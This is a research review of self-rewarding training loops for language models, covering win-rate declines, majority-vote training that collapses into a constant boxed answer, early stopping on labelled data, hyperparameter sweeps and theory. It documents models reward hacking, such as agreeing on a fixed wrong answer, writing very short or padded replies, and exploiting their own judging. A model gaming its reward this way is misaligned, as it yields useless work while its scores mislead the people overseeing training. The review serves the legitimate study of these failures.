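
The main text covers two rounds, and an appendix adds the third. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, with LC for length-controlled and WR for the raw rate:

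| Method | Zephyr 7B, LC | Zephyr 7B, WR | Llama 3 8B, LC | Llama 3 8B, WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.69 | 10.71 | 18.20 | 15.50 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge, round 1 | 15.36 | 17.81 | 20.30 | 21.31 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge, round 2 | 14.14 | 17.89 | 21.80 | 22.42 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge, round 3 | 13.95 | 17.23 | 16.86 | 19.78 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 | 17.67 | 25.08 | 25.77 |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.71 | 20.16 | 27.55 | 30.99 |
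| DICE, round 3 | 14.02 | 15.30 | 20.61 | 26.18 |

Every score fell in the third round. The abstract reports that DICE improves the length-controlled rate by more than 8 points on every model tried, which is true at round 2, where the gains are 8.02 and 9.35. By round 3 they had shrunk to 1.33 and 2.41, so one additional round cost DICE about three-quarters of its gain on Llama 3 and more than four-fifths on Zephyr. The LLM-as-a-Judge loop barely moved on Zephyr, but on Llama 3 it ended below the model it started from. (The Llama 3 base scores come from another team's evaluation, so that last comparison is a little less exact.)

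Chen and colleagues counted the earlier DPO training of their base models as a first iteration, so their second round is comparable to M3 in the original experiment, and their third is a round that Yuan and colleagues didn't run. Chen's team calls the lack of continued improvement a known problem in the field and suspects that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

DICE also shows that a program can make some of these choices. A search set the strength of the length penalty so that chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length, which cut the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21. In one test on Zephyr, this raised the length-controlled rate from 13.32% to 18.88%, and doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.40%. But the team chose $\beta$ and the share of old preference data by their results on AlpacaEval 2, the outside benchmark they then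 reported. The same values for the share of old data also came out best on another benchmark.

#### A shrinking difference between good and bad answers

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why such loops become less effective. They ran standard Self-Rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the two scores shrank by a factor of nine. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, so even the rejected answers are decent.

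The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each parameter change, shows why this could matter:

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla \ln p(y_w) - \nabla \ln p(y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The last bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, these pushes nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of this bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so learning stops as the distance goes to zero.

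An agent stops changing when its update vanishes, so by this argument performance should level off rather than fall as it did in DICE. A fall could come from pairs of responses that differ in wording but hardly in quality, because the update stays large even though the judge's choice between them is close to a guess.

The loop in this experiment had not stalled. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.99% to 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% over the four rounds, even as the gap closed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, the score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, well within the margin of error. The team trained for one epoch per round and reports no changes to the recipe between rounds, so this is some of the better evidence that a self-rewarding loop can run for four rounds with little intervention.

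Their remedy takes rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained version when those score higher. Two rounds with the remedy beat four ordinary rounds, with a length-controlled rate of 27.94% against 19.92%, but two rounds are too few to show that it lasts. When the team replaced the self-judge with the outside 13-billion-parameter judge AutoJ, the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87% between the two rounds, while the raw rate kept rising.

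#### Why the longer runs disagree

Four teams have run ordinary Self-Rewarding, with scores out of 5, for at least three self-rewarded rounds and published length-controlled rates for each:

| Run | Model | Prompts | Start | Rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, after DPO | Same set every round | 18.20 | 16.86 by round 3, after 20.30 and 21.80 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 4,000 drawn at random each round | 23.52 | 26.74, 24.82, 24.01 |
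| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | New set every round | 8.73 | 13.29, 17.00, 17.54, 19.92 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, baseline | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5,000 sampled each round | 25.47 | 26.93, 30.38, 34.87, 35.49 |

The rows can be compared by direction but not by level, because the teams used different versions of GPT-4 to judge the benchmark. Two runs declined and two kept improving. The baseline in the last row is the only one of the four whose published recipe changed between rounds.

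The run by Zhou and colleagues repeats the pattern in the original experiment most closely. Its raw win rate rose from 26.09% to 28.44% over the three rounds, while its answers grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. Only the length-controlled rate fell, and the team warned of a "false improvement". Yuan and colleagues published only raw rates, and their model's answers more than doubled in length, so a similar decline may have gone unnoticed. The pattern can also appear without self-judging. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a separate reward model graded the answers. Without a length penalty, they had grown to about three times the length of GPT-4's by the third round, and the length-controlled rate was 12%, far below the raw rate.

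Reused prompts may explain part of the drop that Chen and colleagues saw, but Zhou's team drew new prompts each round and their run still declined. A weak judge is a likely cause of that decline. On a benchmark of known preferences, the Instruct model judged correctly about 60% of the time and the plain Mistral model about 50%, the same as guessing. Chen's models had no training as judges, whereas Llama 2 70B was trained on 1,630 judging examples. Chen's rounds also lasted a fixed 300 steps, with no outside check to end them early. None of these teams changed the prompts, the judge and the stopping rule one at a time, so we can't tell which made the difference.

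Tests with answer keys are inconclusive too. In *CREAM* (2024), an ordinary Self-Rewarding loop on Llama 3 lost about half a point on four of five benchmarks in its second self-rewarded round and gained on the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the ordinary loop on mathematics as a baseline in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). Over three self-rewarded rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model went from an average of 51.9% to 50.2%, 51.1% and 53.1%, and their 72-billion-parameter model went from 57.1% to 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8%. Most of that last drop comes from about six problems on two small competition tests, so it overstates the decline. Theory offers little help for now, because *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop whose reward is the model's own log-probability, not a score out of 5.

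Nobody in this group continued the original Llama 2 experiment. The nearest substitute is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Wang and colleagues trained for four self-rewarded rounds, twice as many as Yuan's team ran. Its length-controlled win rate went from 29.42% to 33.51%, 33.14% and 35.57%, and its Arena-Hard score rose every time, from 26.2 to 38.9. Both benchmarks depend on GPT-4o's preferences, and the team published results on tests with answer keys only for the 8-billion-parameter model. That model's accuracy on science, maths, factual questions and code was slightly higher after four rounds than before the first, without the steady losses Llama 2 showed after two.

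## Self-Rewarded Training: a collapse removed by stopping on labelled data

Training loops in which a chatbot grades its own answers are hard to judge over the long run, because most of the evidence comes from another model's preferences. Mathematics problems have answer keys, which researchers can leave out of training and still use to measure its effects. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Despite the similar name, this is a much simpler judge than the one in the Meta experiment.

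On the hardest training set, self-rewarded training improved the agent's performance for several hundred steps, and then it collapsed. The team's first remedy was to stop training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known correct answers to decide when.

### The majority-vote reward

For each question the agent writes $n$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_n$, with $n = 32$ in the experiments. If $a(y_i)$ is the final answer in solution $y_i$, the reward is

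$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y_i) = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the most common of the $n$ answers.

One question in the paper asks how many positive perfect squares less than 2023 are divisible by 5. The answer is 8 (the squares of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40). Suppose the agent writes five solutions with final answers 8, 8, 8, 9 and 44. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), subtracts from each reward the average of the other four. Each solution that answers 8 gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and each of the other two gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so the training step makes 8 more likely.

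Now suppose the agent tends to count zero as a positive square, and its answers are 9, 9, 9, 8 and 44. The arithmetic is the same, but the step makes 9 more likely and penalizes the correct answer, 8.

Early in training, most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, cites a case in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were. If two of ten solutions end in 9 and the other eight end in eight different wrong numbers, the majority answer is wrong, but those eight solutions still correctly get a reward of 0. This protection weakens as the agent's answers converge, which the reward is designed to encourage. Once all ten solutions end in 9, all ten rewards are wrong.

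### Why a constant answer earns the maximum

With many samples, the majority answer is almost always the agent's most likely answer. If $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent gives answer $a$ to question $x$, the average reward on that question is about

$$\max_a \; p(a \mid x)$$

This expression does not include the true answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the agent always gives the same answer to the question, right or wrong. An agent that answered "1" to every question would therefore get the maximum score, just like an agent that answered every question correctly.

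*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for a single question, showing that training drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1 and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. If this happened on each question separately, the agent would end up about as accurate as its original majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single try. This effect alone does not explain why an agent would give the same answer to every question.

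The collapse also depends on one set of parameters handling all the questions. On a stream of new problems, the agent earns a high reward only if its answers to each problem agree with one another. It can achieve this by solving hard problems reliably, but giving the same answer regardless of the problem is much easier and works on all of them. Once the agent does this, every solution gets the same reward, the subtraction leaves zero, and the vote provides no training signal to return to solving the problems.

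The constant answer maximizes the vote reward but not SRT's whole objective, which also includes a drift penalty. A strong enough penalty would outweigh the reward gained from the constant answer, but the one used in the paper was too weak to prevent collapse.

### Several hundred good steps

The main agent was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model already trained heavily on mathematics. The team trained it on three sets of problems: MATH-12K, competition problems of mixed difficulty; past exams from the AIME, a hard American school competition; and DAPO, a larger and more difficult collection. The held-out tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and problems from the easier AMC competition. Each score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. The team also trained agents on the true answers for comparison and repeated the experiment on a larger model.

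| Training set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-12K | Gains similar to training on true answers; collapse when training went past two epochs | Stable |
| AIME 1983–2023 | Similar to training on true answers or better, over 10 epochs | Mixed |
| DAPO | Early gains, then collapse | Collapse |

On DAPO, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with training on true answers. It peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed on all three tests, while the agent trained on true answers kept improving. Around the collapse, the self-assigned reward and the distance from the base model both jumped. Both jumps can be detected without an answer key, so either could in principle be used to decide when to stop training.

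By step 1,200 the agent answered every question with a few unrelated words or symbols and a boxed "1". It answered the perfect-squares question with "espionage" and then the 1. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so "1" is almost always wrong.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found, in an independent experiment, that majority-vote training collapsed on MATH and a version of DAPO. That agent settled on "0", and in one example it boxed the 0 after correct reasoning. The difference between 0 and 1 fits the theory well, since the reward depends only on agreement and any fixed answer can earn it.

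On MATH-12K, a researcher who stopped after two epochs could have truthfully reported that SRT matched training on true answers and stayed stable.

On AIME, by contrast, ten passes over the old papers produced no collapse. Nor did the agent collapse when the team trained it directly on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. It soon gave one fixed answer to nearly every question, but the answers differed between questions and accuracy stayed high. The team conjectures that on such a small set the agent quickly settles on an answer to each problem, after which the rewards are all equal and provide no further training signal, whereas with thousands of fresh problems the rewards keep pushing the agent toward consistency.

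But a small training set can't be enough by itself. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training on AIME 2025. Almost none of its majority answers were correct at any stage. The agreement among its answers rose almost to 1 while its accuracy fell to zero. So the model also needs to answer a fair share of the questions correctly at the start.

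The SRT paper also reports that the project used about 8,000 GPU hours, including preliminary studies and failed runs, and that reproducing all the final results would take about 1,000. Most of the computing therefore went into work that readers can't inspect.

### Why the early gains are real, and what they leave out

Majority voting gives a model no new information about any single question, so it's surprising that the early gains rival those from training on true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer the best explanation so far in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with true answers and once with majority votes, and compared the parameter changes.

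Less than 1% of the change in the agent's output on a question came from that question's own contribution to the training step, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The errors pushed the agent in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled, while the correct votes pushed it in the same direction.

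Errors don't cancel when they share a pattern. In a test on a smaller model, flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the expected direction of the step unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule about answer length reduced the step's match with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. Answering "1" to every question is also a patterned error, which may explain why the loop could run well for hundreds of steps and then fail suddenly when that answer becomes common. This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues report results only up to step 20. Over the nine steps in which they tracked the errors, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

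Their results also show that average accuracy, the measure used in SRT, makes the method look better than it is. By step 20, training with majority votes had raised the accuracy of a single attempt on a set of 500 maths problems by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points with true answers. It had raised the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with true answers. The agent had therefore become much more consistent, but the majority vote, which judges its answers during this training, had barely improved.

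The SRT results come from Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues note that these models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gain may therefore have little to do with the vote.

### A stop that needs 174 answers

The team's simplest remedy was early stopping. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, measured the agent's accuracy on them using the true answers, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this checkpoint was close to the best on all of them.

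This is a proper way to select a model, because the 174 problems are separate from both the training problems and the tests, so the choice doesn't inflate the test scores. The sample is also large enough to detect a collapse. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.25/174}$, or 3.8 points. That would make a slow decline hard to detect, but a fall to almost nothing would still be clear. A program could also apply the rule without supervision.

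Stopping on labelled data also supplies ground truth to a loop that its inventors describe as needing no external annotation. The model isn't trained on the 174 answers, which are used only to decide when training ends. Stopping at that point gives a model about as good as one trained on true answers, whereas the same procedure, if left to continue without the answers, produces a model that replies "espionage" and 1.

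Training on even a small set of labelled problems can improve a model a lot. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the SRT agent, on just eight problems with true answers. Its accuracy on the 500-problem maths test rose by 29.7 points, and a run with 2,048 problems was doing no better on the maths tests at the same training step. However, the researchers had used true answers to discard problems that the model always or never solved, and some of the Qwen gain may again have little to do with correctness. Llama 3.2 gained only 10.8 points from eight problems. Still, a fair baseline for SRT with early stopping would be an agent trained directly on those 174 problems.

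In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of comparison in an older field, weakly supervised learning, which trains models on easily produced but error-prone "weak" labels, such as those from keyword rules. They noticed that the field's best methods used correctly labelled validation examples to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. On eight language datasets, every method outperformed the weak labels when it used correctly labelled examples for these decisions. When the researchers used weak labels instead, the methods barely outperformed those labels and did no better than with randomly drawn settings. On most of the datasets, training directly on the correctly labelled examples worked better once there were more than about ten per category.

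SRT has a stronger case than those methods because its agent improves for hundreds of steps before anyone consults a true answer. The labelled problems only preserve this gain, but a claim about unattended training depends on preserving it.

True answers can also be used in training, but this seems to take more of them than stopping does. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems well, but not when they chose them at random. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the strategy that substantially reduced collapse chose from problems whose majority answer was wrong, and finding those requires an answer key for the whole pool. Stopping needs answers only to locate the peak, but it also ends the self-improvement there.

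### OpenAI measured the same fix and declined to count it

Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) had dealt with a similar choice differently. The researchers trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

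If the weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on true labels scores 80%, and a strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 70%, the PGR is 50%.

When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point according to the true labels would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On standard language tasks, it would have added 15 points compared with training to the end and 10 points compared with stopping according to the weak labels, so the weak labels provided only a third of the gain.

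The paper says that stopping on labelled data "cheats" and that a criterion using true labels "does not constitute a valid method". It reports the gain from stopping early as a measure of how much the model overfits to its supervisor's errors, and keeps the end-of-training result as the main one. A footnote adds that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy.

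The two teams reached different conclusions because they were solving different problems. SRT's stated aim is to avoid the cost of building an answer key for every problem, and a method that needs only 1% of the key removes almost all of that cost. OpenAI's experiment was about a future in which nobody can write the key, so using one would assume away the problem it was studying. The SRT result therefore supports the claim that the method makes training cheaper in mathematics, where people can still check answers, but it doesn't show that the same loop would work on questions people can't check, because the 174 answers wouldn't exist.

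OpenAI's team also found that early stopping could be partly replaced by adding a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, this term reduced the advantage of stopping on true labels rather than weak ones from about 15 points to about 5.

### Two remedies that change the training

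The SRT team tried two other remedies, and both can work without true answers.

One remedy was to use a fixed answer key. The program took a majority vote of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to each training question once and stored the results as the key. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, because the agent could no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every question. If the stored answer is 8, an agent that answers "1" gets no reward. At worst, following this reward teaches the agent the original model's mistakes, so the remedy is a good candidate for unattended training.

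The drawback of a frozen judge is that it can never improve. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the parameter change that true answers would have. This seems to conflict with SRT's finding of similar accuracy, but the two results may both be right. The teams used different models, and the SRT team measured accuracy after training while Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of the training steps.

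The other remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The team selected these problems either by the share of the base model's attempts that were correct or by the share that agreed with the majority answer. The first method requires true answers for the whole dataset, far more than the 1% used for stopping, while the second requires none. Both versions ran for three epochs without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with true answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable when trained on the same problems.

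This looks like the most encouraging result in the paper, since the second version uses no ground truth anywhere in the loop. But the self-assigned reward on the easy problems quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, which left the agent with little to learn from. The team suspects this is why it didn't learn to cheat within their computing budget, and they warn that more training could still lead to collapse. If the loop is stable only because the agent has nearly stopped learning, its stability is weak evidence for long-run self-improvement.

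### From a limitation to the main finding

The paper's abstract changed between its first two versions. The first, from May 2025, began by reporting that the algorithm quickly rivalled training on true answers without using any. It then presented reward hacking as a limitation, in which the reward can come to favour confident, wrong answers. It did not mention that the agent ended up useless, although the body of the paper showed this plainly.

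The second version still reports that majority voting improves the agent, and adds that it improves the agent's feedback for later training. But it also reports that prolonged training leads to "sudden and complete performance collapse". Its abstract describes feedback design as the central challenge and proposes research on how to sustain self-improvement for longer, rather than offering early stopping as the answer. The method that the first version presented as a promising algorithm with a caveat is now presented as evidence of how this kind of self-training fails.

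## Tuning the settings: what sweeps of self-generated rewards found

Self-Rewarded Training failed on its hardest problems with the settings its inventors used, but a stronger drift penalty or more answers per question might have prevented this. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* by tuning five rewards that a model can compute without an answer key. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from checking answers against a key.) Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

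### Sixty settings

The agent was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. It trained on about 17,000 problems from DAPO, the collection on which Self-Rewarded Training had collapsed. One of the five rewards was the majority vote. The other four measure how sure the agent is of each token (a word or part of a word):

- Self-certainty rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform.
- Token-level entropy rewards low average uncertainty about the next token.
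- Trajectory-level entropy rewards a high average log-probability for the tokens the agent wrote.
- Probability rewards a high probability for the whole answer.

An agent can score well on most of these rewards without solving any problems. Under the probability reward, it learned to write very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, a twenty-token answer scores 0.12 and a five-token answer scores 0.59. Under the two entropy rewards, it padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Training on the majority vote or self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

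For each reward, the team changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept the others at their defaults. That makes 12 settings per reward and 60 in all, each with one pass through the problems, or about 265 steps. These are the results for the majority vote:

| Hyperparameter | Values tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the agent's sampling) | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; best at 1.0; longer stability but a lower peak at 1.2 |
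| Mini-batch size | 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| Drift penalty | None, 0.005 | Delay of about 40 steps, with more erratic training |
| Answers per question | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; none during the pass at 4 or 8 |

The agent answers 64 questions at a time, and the mini-batch size is the number of questions used for each parameter change. He and colleagues count each batch of 64 questions as one step, so a step at mini-batch size 1 contains 64 parameter changes. They attribute the early collapse at this size to stale rewards, because the later changes in each step use answers from an older version of the agent. But 20 of these steps contain 1,280 changes, so the agent may have collapsed early partly because each step changed its parameters so many times.

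The token-level entropy, trajectory-level entropy and probability rewards behaved much like the majority vote, except that a temperature of 1.2 delayed their collapse considerably. With self-certainty, however, changing the mini-batch size or the number of answers made little difference, and the agent neither collapsed nor improved much.

He and colleagues conclude that tuning changes when collapse happens, not whether it does. The sweep can't establish this on its own, because several runs reached the end of the pass without collapsing. The main evidence is a longer run that, according to an extended version of the paper, combined everything they had learned about stability and still collapsed after about four passes. The conference version describes this run in one sentence and shows no curve. They kept the learning rate fixed throughout the sweep, so training might have lasted longer at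 a lower rate.

Still, the sweep shows how easily tuning can hide a collapse. A researcher with only enough computing power for one pass could try a few settings, find one that doesn't collapse before the pass ends, and report in good faith that the method is stable. The researcher would also need true answers, as this team did, to tell which settings were stable.

### Why the majority answer takes over

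The paper explains the decline by a rich-get-richer effect. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives its current majority answer to a question. If training on that vote ran to completion with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the probability would become

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2 and the answer's probability $p$ starts at 0.30, successive updates raise $p$ to 0.46, 0.63, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.93, and after ten updates it is above 0.99.

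In practice the agent moves only part of the way before it votes again:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the share of the distance that update $k$ covers. If this share is 0.1, the first update takes $p$ from 0.30 to about 0.32. If the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some minimum share of the distance, then by the theorem $p$ converges to 1, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per update.

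To check the assumptions, the team trained on each of four problems separately, sampling 1,024 answers per step. On one of them, the majority answer's probability rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10, 91.1% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. The majority answer stayed the same on all four.

The formula may also explain why the drift penalty helped so little. The derivation measures drift from the agent before each update, so the penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the process at the first $p^*$. But at the sweep's setting of $\beta = 0.005$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, which makes even the first $p^*$ practically 1.

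The theorem covers one question at a time, so by itself it predicts that accuracy will match the original model's majority vote rather than collapse. One of the paper's own results exceeds that accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with the majority-vote reward on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, reached an average accuracy of 68.1%, while the original model's majority vote over 1,024 attempts scored 50.8%. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. Wilson and colleagues found that training on one question changes the answers to others, an effect the theorem leaves out.

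Those effects were harmful in another experiment. The team collected answers and votes from the starting model once, for 1,024 questions, then updated the model's parameters 1,024 times using only that material. The agent's agreement with itself reached 100%, while its accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. The stable version of Self-Rewarded Training also used fixed votes, but its agent kept writing fresh answers, which may explain why it remained stable.

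### Seven models and their collapse steps

He and colleagues also measured how long different models last. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of the agent's answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, almost every answer matches a wrong majority, so the measure marks a late stage of the collapse.

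| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain on AIME 2024 from training on true answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 |

A 100-step experiment would have recorded two of these seven collapses, a 200-step experiment three, and a 300-step experiment six. A team that trained only Qwen3-8B-Base for 300 steps would have recorded no collapse, although the model's test scores might already have been falling. If these runs used the sweep's batch size, Qwen3-1.7B-Base crossed the threshold about 15 steps after an ordinary one-pass experiment would have ended.

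The models that lasted longest also gained most from training on true answers, so the team proposes the measure as a low-compute way to choose a base model. Calculating reward accuracy requires true answers, although the team writes that the measure needs none. An unattended system could instead monitor for agreement near 100%, but agreement would also be that high if the agent had solved its questions.

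The exact step numbers are not robust. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable for a full pass, while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached complete agreement by step 180. In the table, however, the mathematics model collapses first. The team also concluded from that comparison that smaller models last longer, yet Qwen3-8B-Base lasts about 100 steps longer than its 1.7-billion-parameter relative.

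Further training before the loop starts can matter as much as the model family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200.

The choice of training set can also hide a collapse by changing the length of the run. The team trained for one pass on each of four collections. The two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, showed clear reward hacking, while scores on the two smaller ones were steady or rising. The paper attributes the difference to dataset size, but one pass through 8,000 problems lasts only about 125 steps, and the larger collections took several times as long.

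According to the abstract, the timing of collapse is "determined by model prior rather than engineering choices", where the prior means how well the starting model's confidence matches its correctness. The results from the seven models support the view that the starting model matters. But dismissing engineering choices is too strong, since changing the number of answers per question was enough to move a collapse from beyond the end of the pass to before step 180.

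### Runs that stayed stable

The clearest exception came from small training sets. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but learned to hack the reward with 512 or more. With three seeds each, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

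With 32 problems, each step is a full pass, so the agent practised every problem 600 times. He and colleagues suspect that it learned those particular answers without changing how it approached other problems. Its KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057, about half that of the 512-problem run. That fits their explanation, but the 512-problem run may also have drifted further because it collapsed.

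Training could remain stable even when the majority votes were wrong. The team picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps of training on them, all of its majority answers were wrong, but its accuracy on AIME and AMC problems had risen slightly.

These runs are good evidence that collapse isn't universal, and they lasted 600 steps, more than twice as long as the sweep's runs. They're less encouraging for a system meant to keep improving, because the agent has little left to learn once it always agrees with itself, as with Self-Rewarded Training on AIME. A steady supply of new problems would remove the condition that kept it stable.

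The other exception was self-verification on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the agent must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 94 from 4, 6 and 25 by writing 25 × 4 − 6. In response to a second prompt, the agent then judges whether the expression is correct, and its verdict becomes the reward.

The team trained two base models on 4,000 puzzles for about 500 to 600 steps. Around step 200, the agent's verdicts on its own work became less accurate as it began to exploit its own judging. The verdicts then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while the true success rate kept rising. Stopping training at the first sign of a failing judge would have hidden this recovery, so early stopping can make a self-improving training loop look less stable than it is.

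However, the recovery depended partly on which verification prompt the team chose. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two they tried. A version already trained to follow instructions worked with both and improved from just over 60% to over 80%. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check, and these runs ended well before the 1,000 steps at which the best majority-vote settings failed.

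### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theory paper from January 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that the harm from a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of self-rewarding rounds.

The reward in this theory is the log-probability that the current model gives to its own response. Training on it with a drift penalty raises every response's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results. Suppose the power is 2 and the model's three possible responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely response's probability then rises to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds.

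The theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples per round and $T$ is the number of rounds. The starting model's uncertainty, $\kappa_0$, is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to its most likely response. The uncertainty appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks quickly as $T$ grows.

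The proof assumes that training can reach the best model for the training objective. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the favourite response has a probability of at least $c$ and leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.

The minimum probability is hard to meet for long responses. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at each of 100 positions, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%. The factor $A/\sqrt{n}$, which equals $1/\sqrt{nc}$, then falls below 1 only when each round has more than about 38,000 examples.

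The more basic limitation is that the theorem guarantees a confident agent but not a correct one. An agent that always answers "1" meets the guarantee. The result is compatible with the sharpening theorem, since both describe a model becoming surer of what it already preferred. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* treats this as stability, whereas He and colleagues treat it as a possible route to collapse. The main argument is theoretical, so it involves no run lengths or tuned settings.

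### How much exploration is enough

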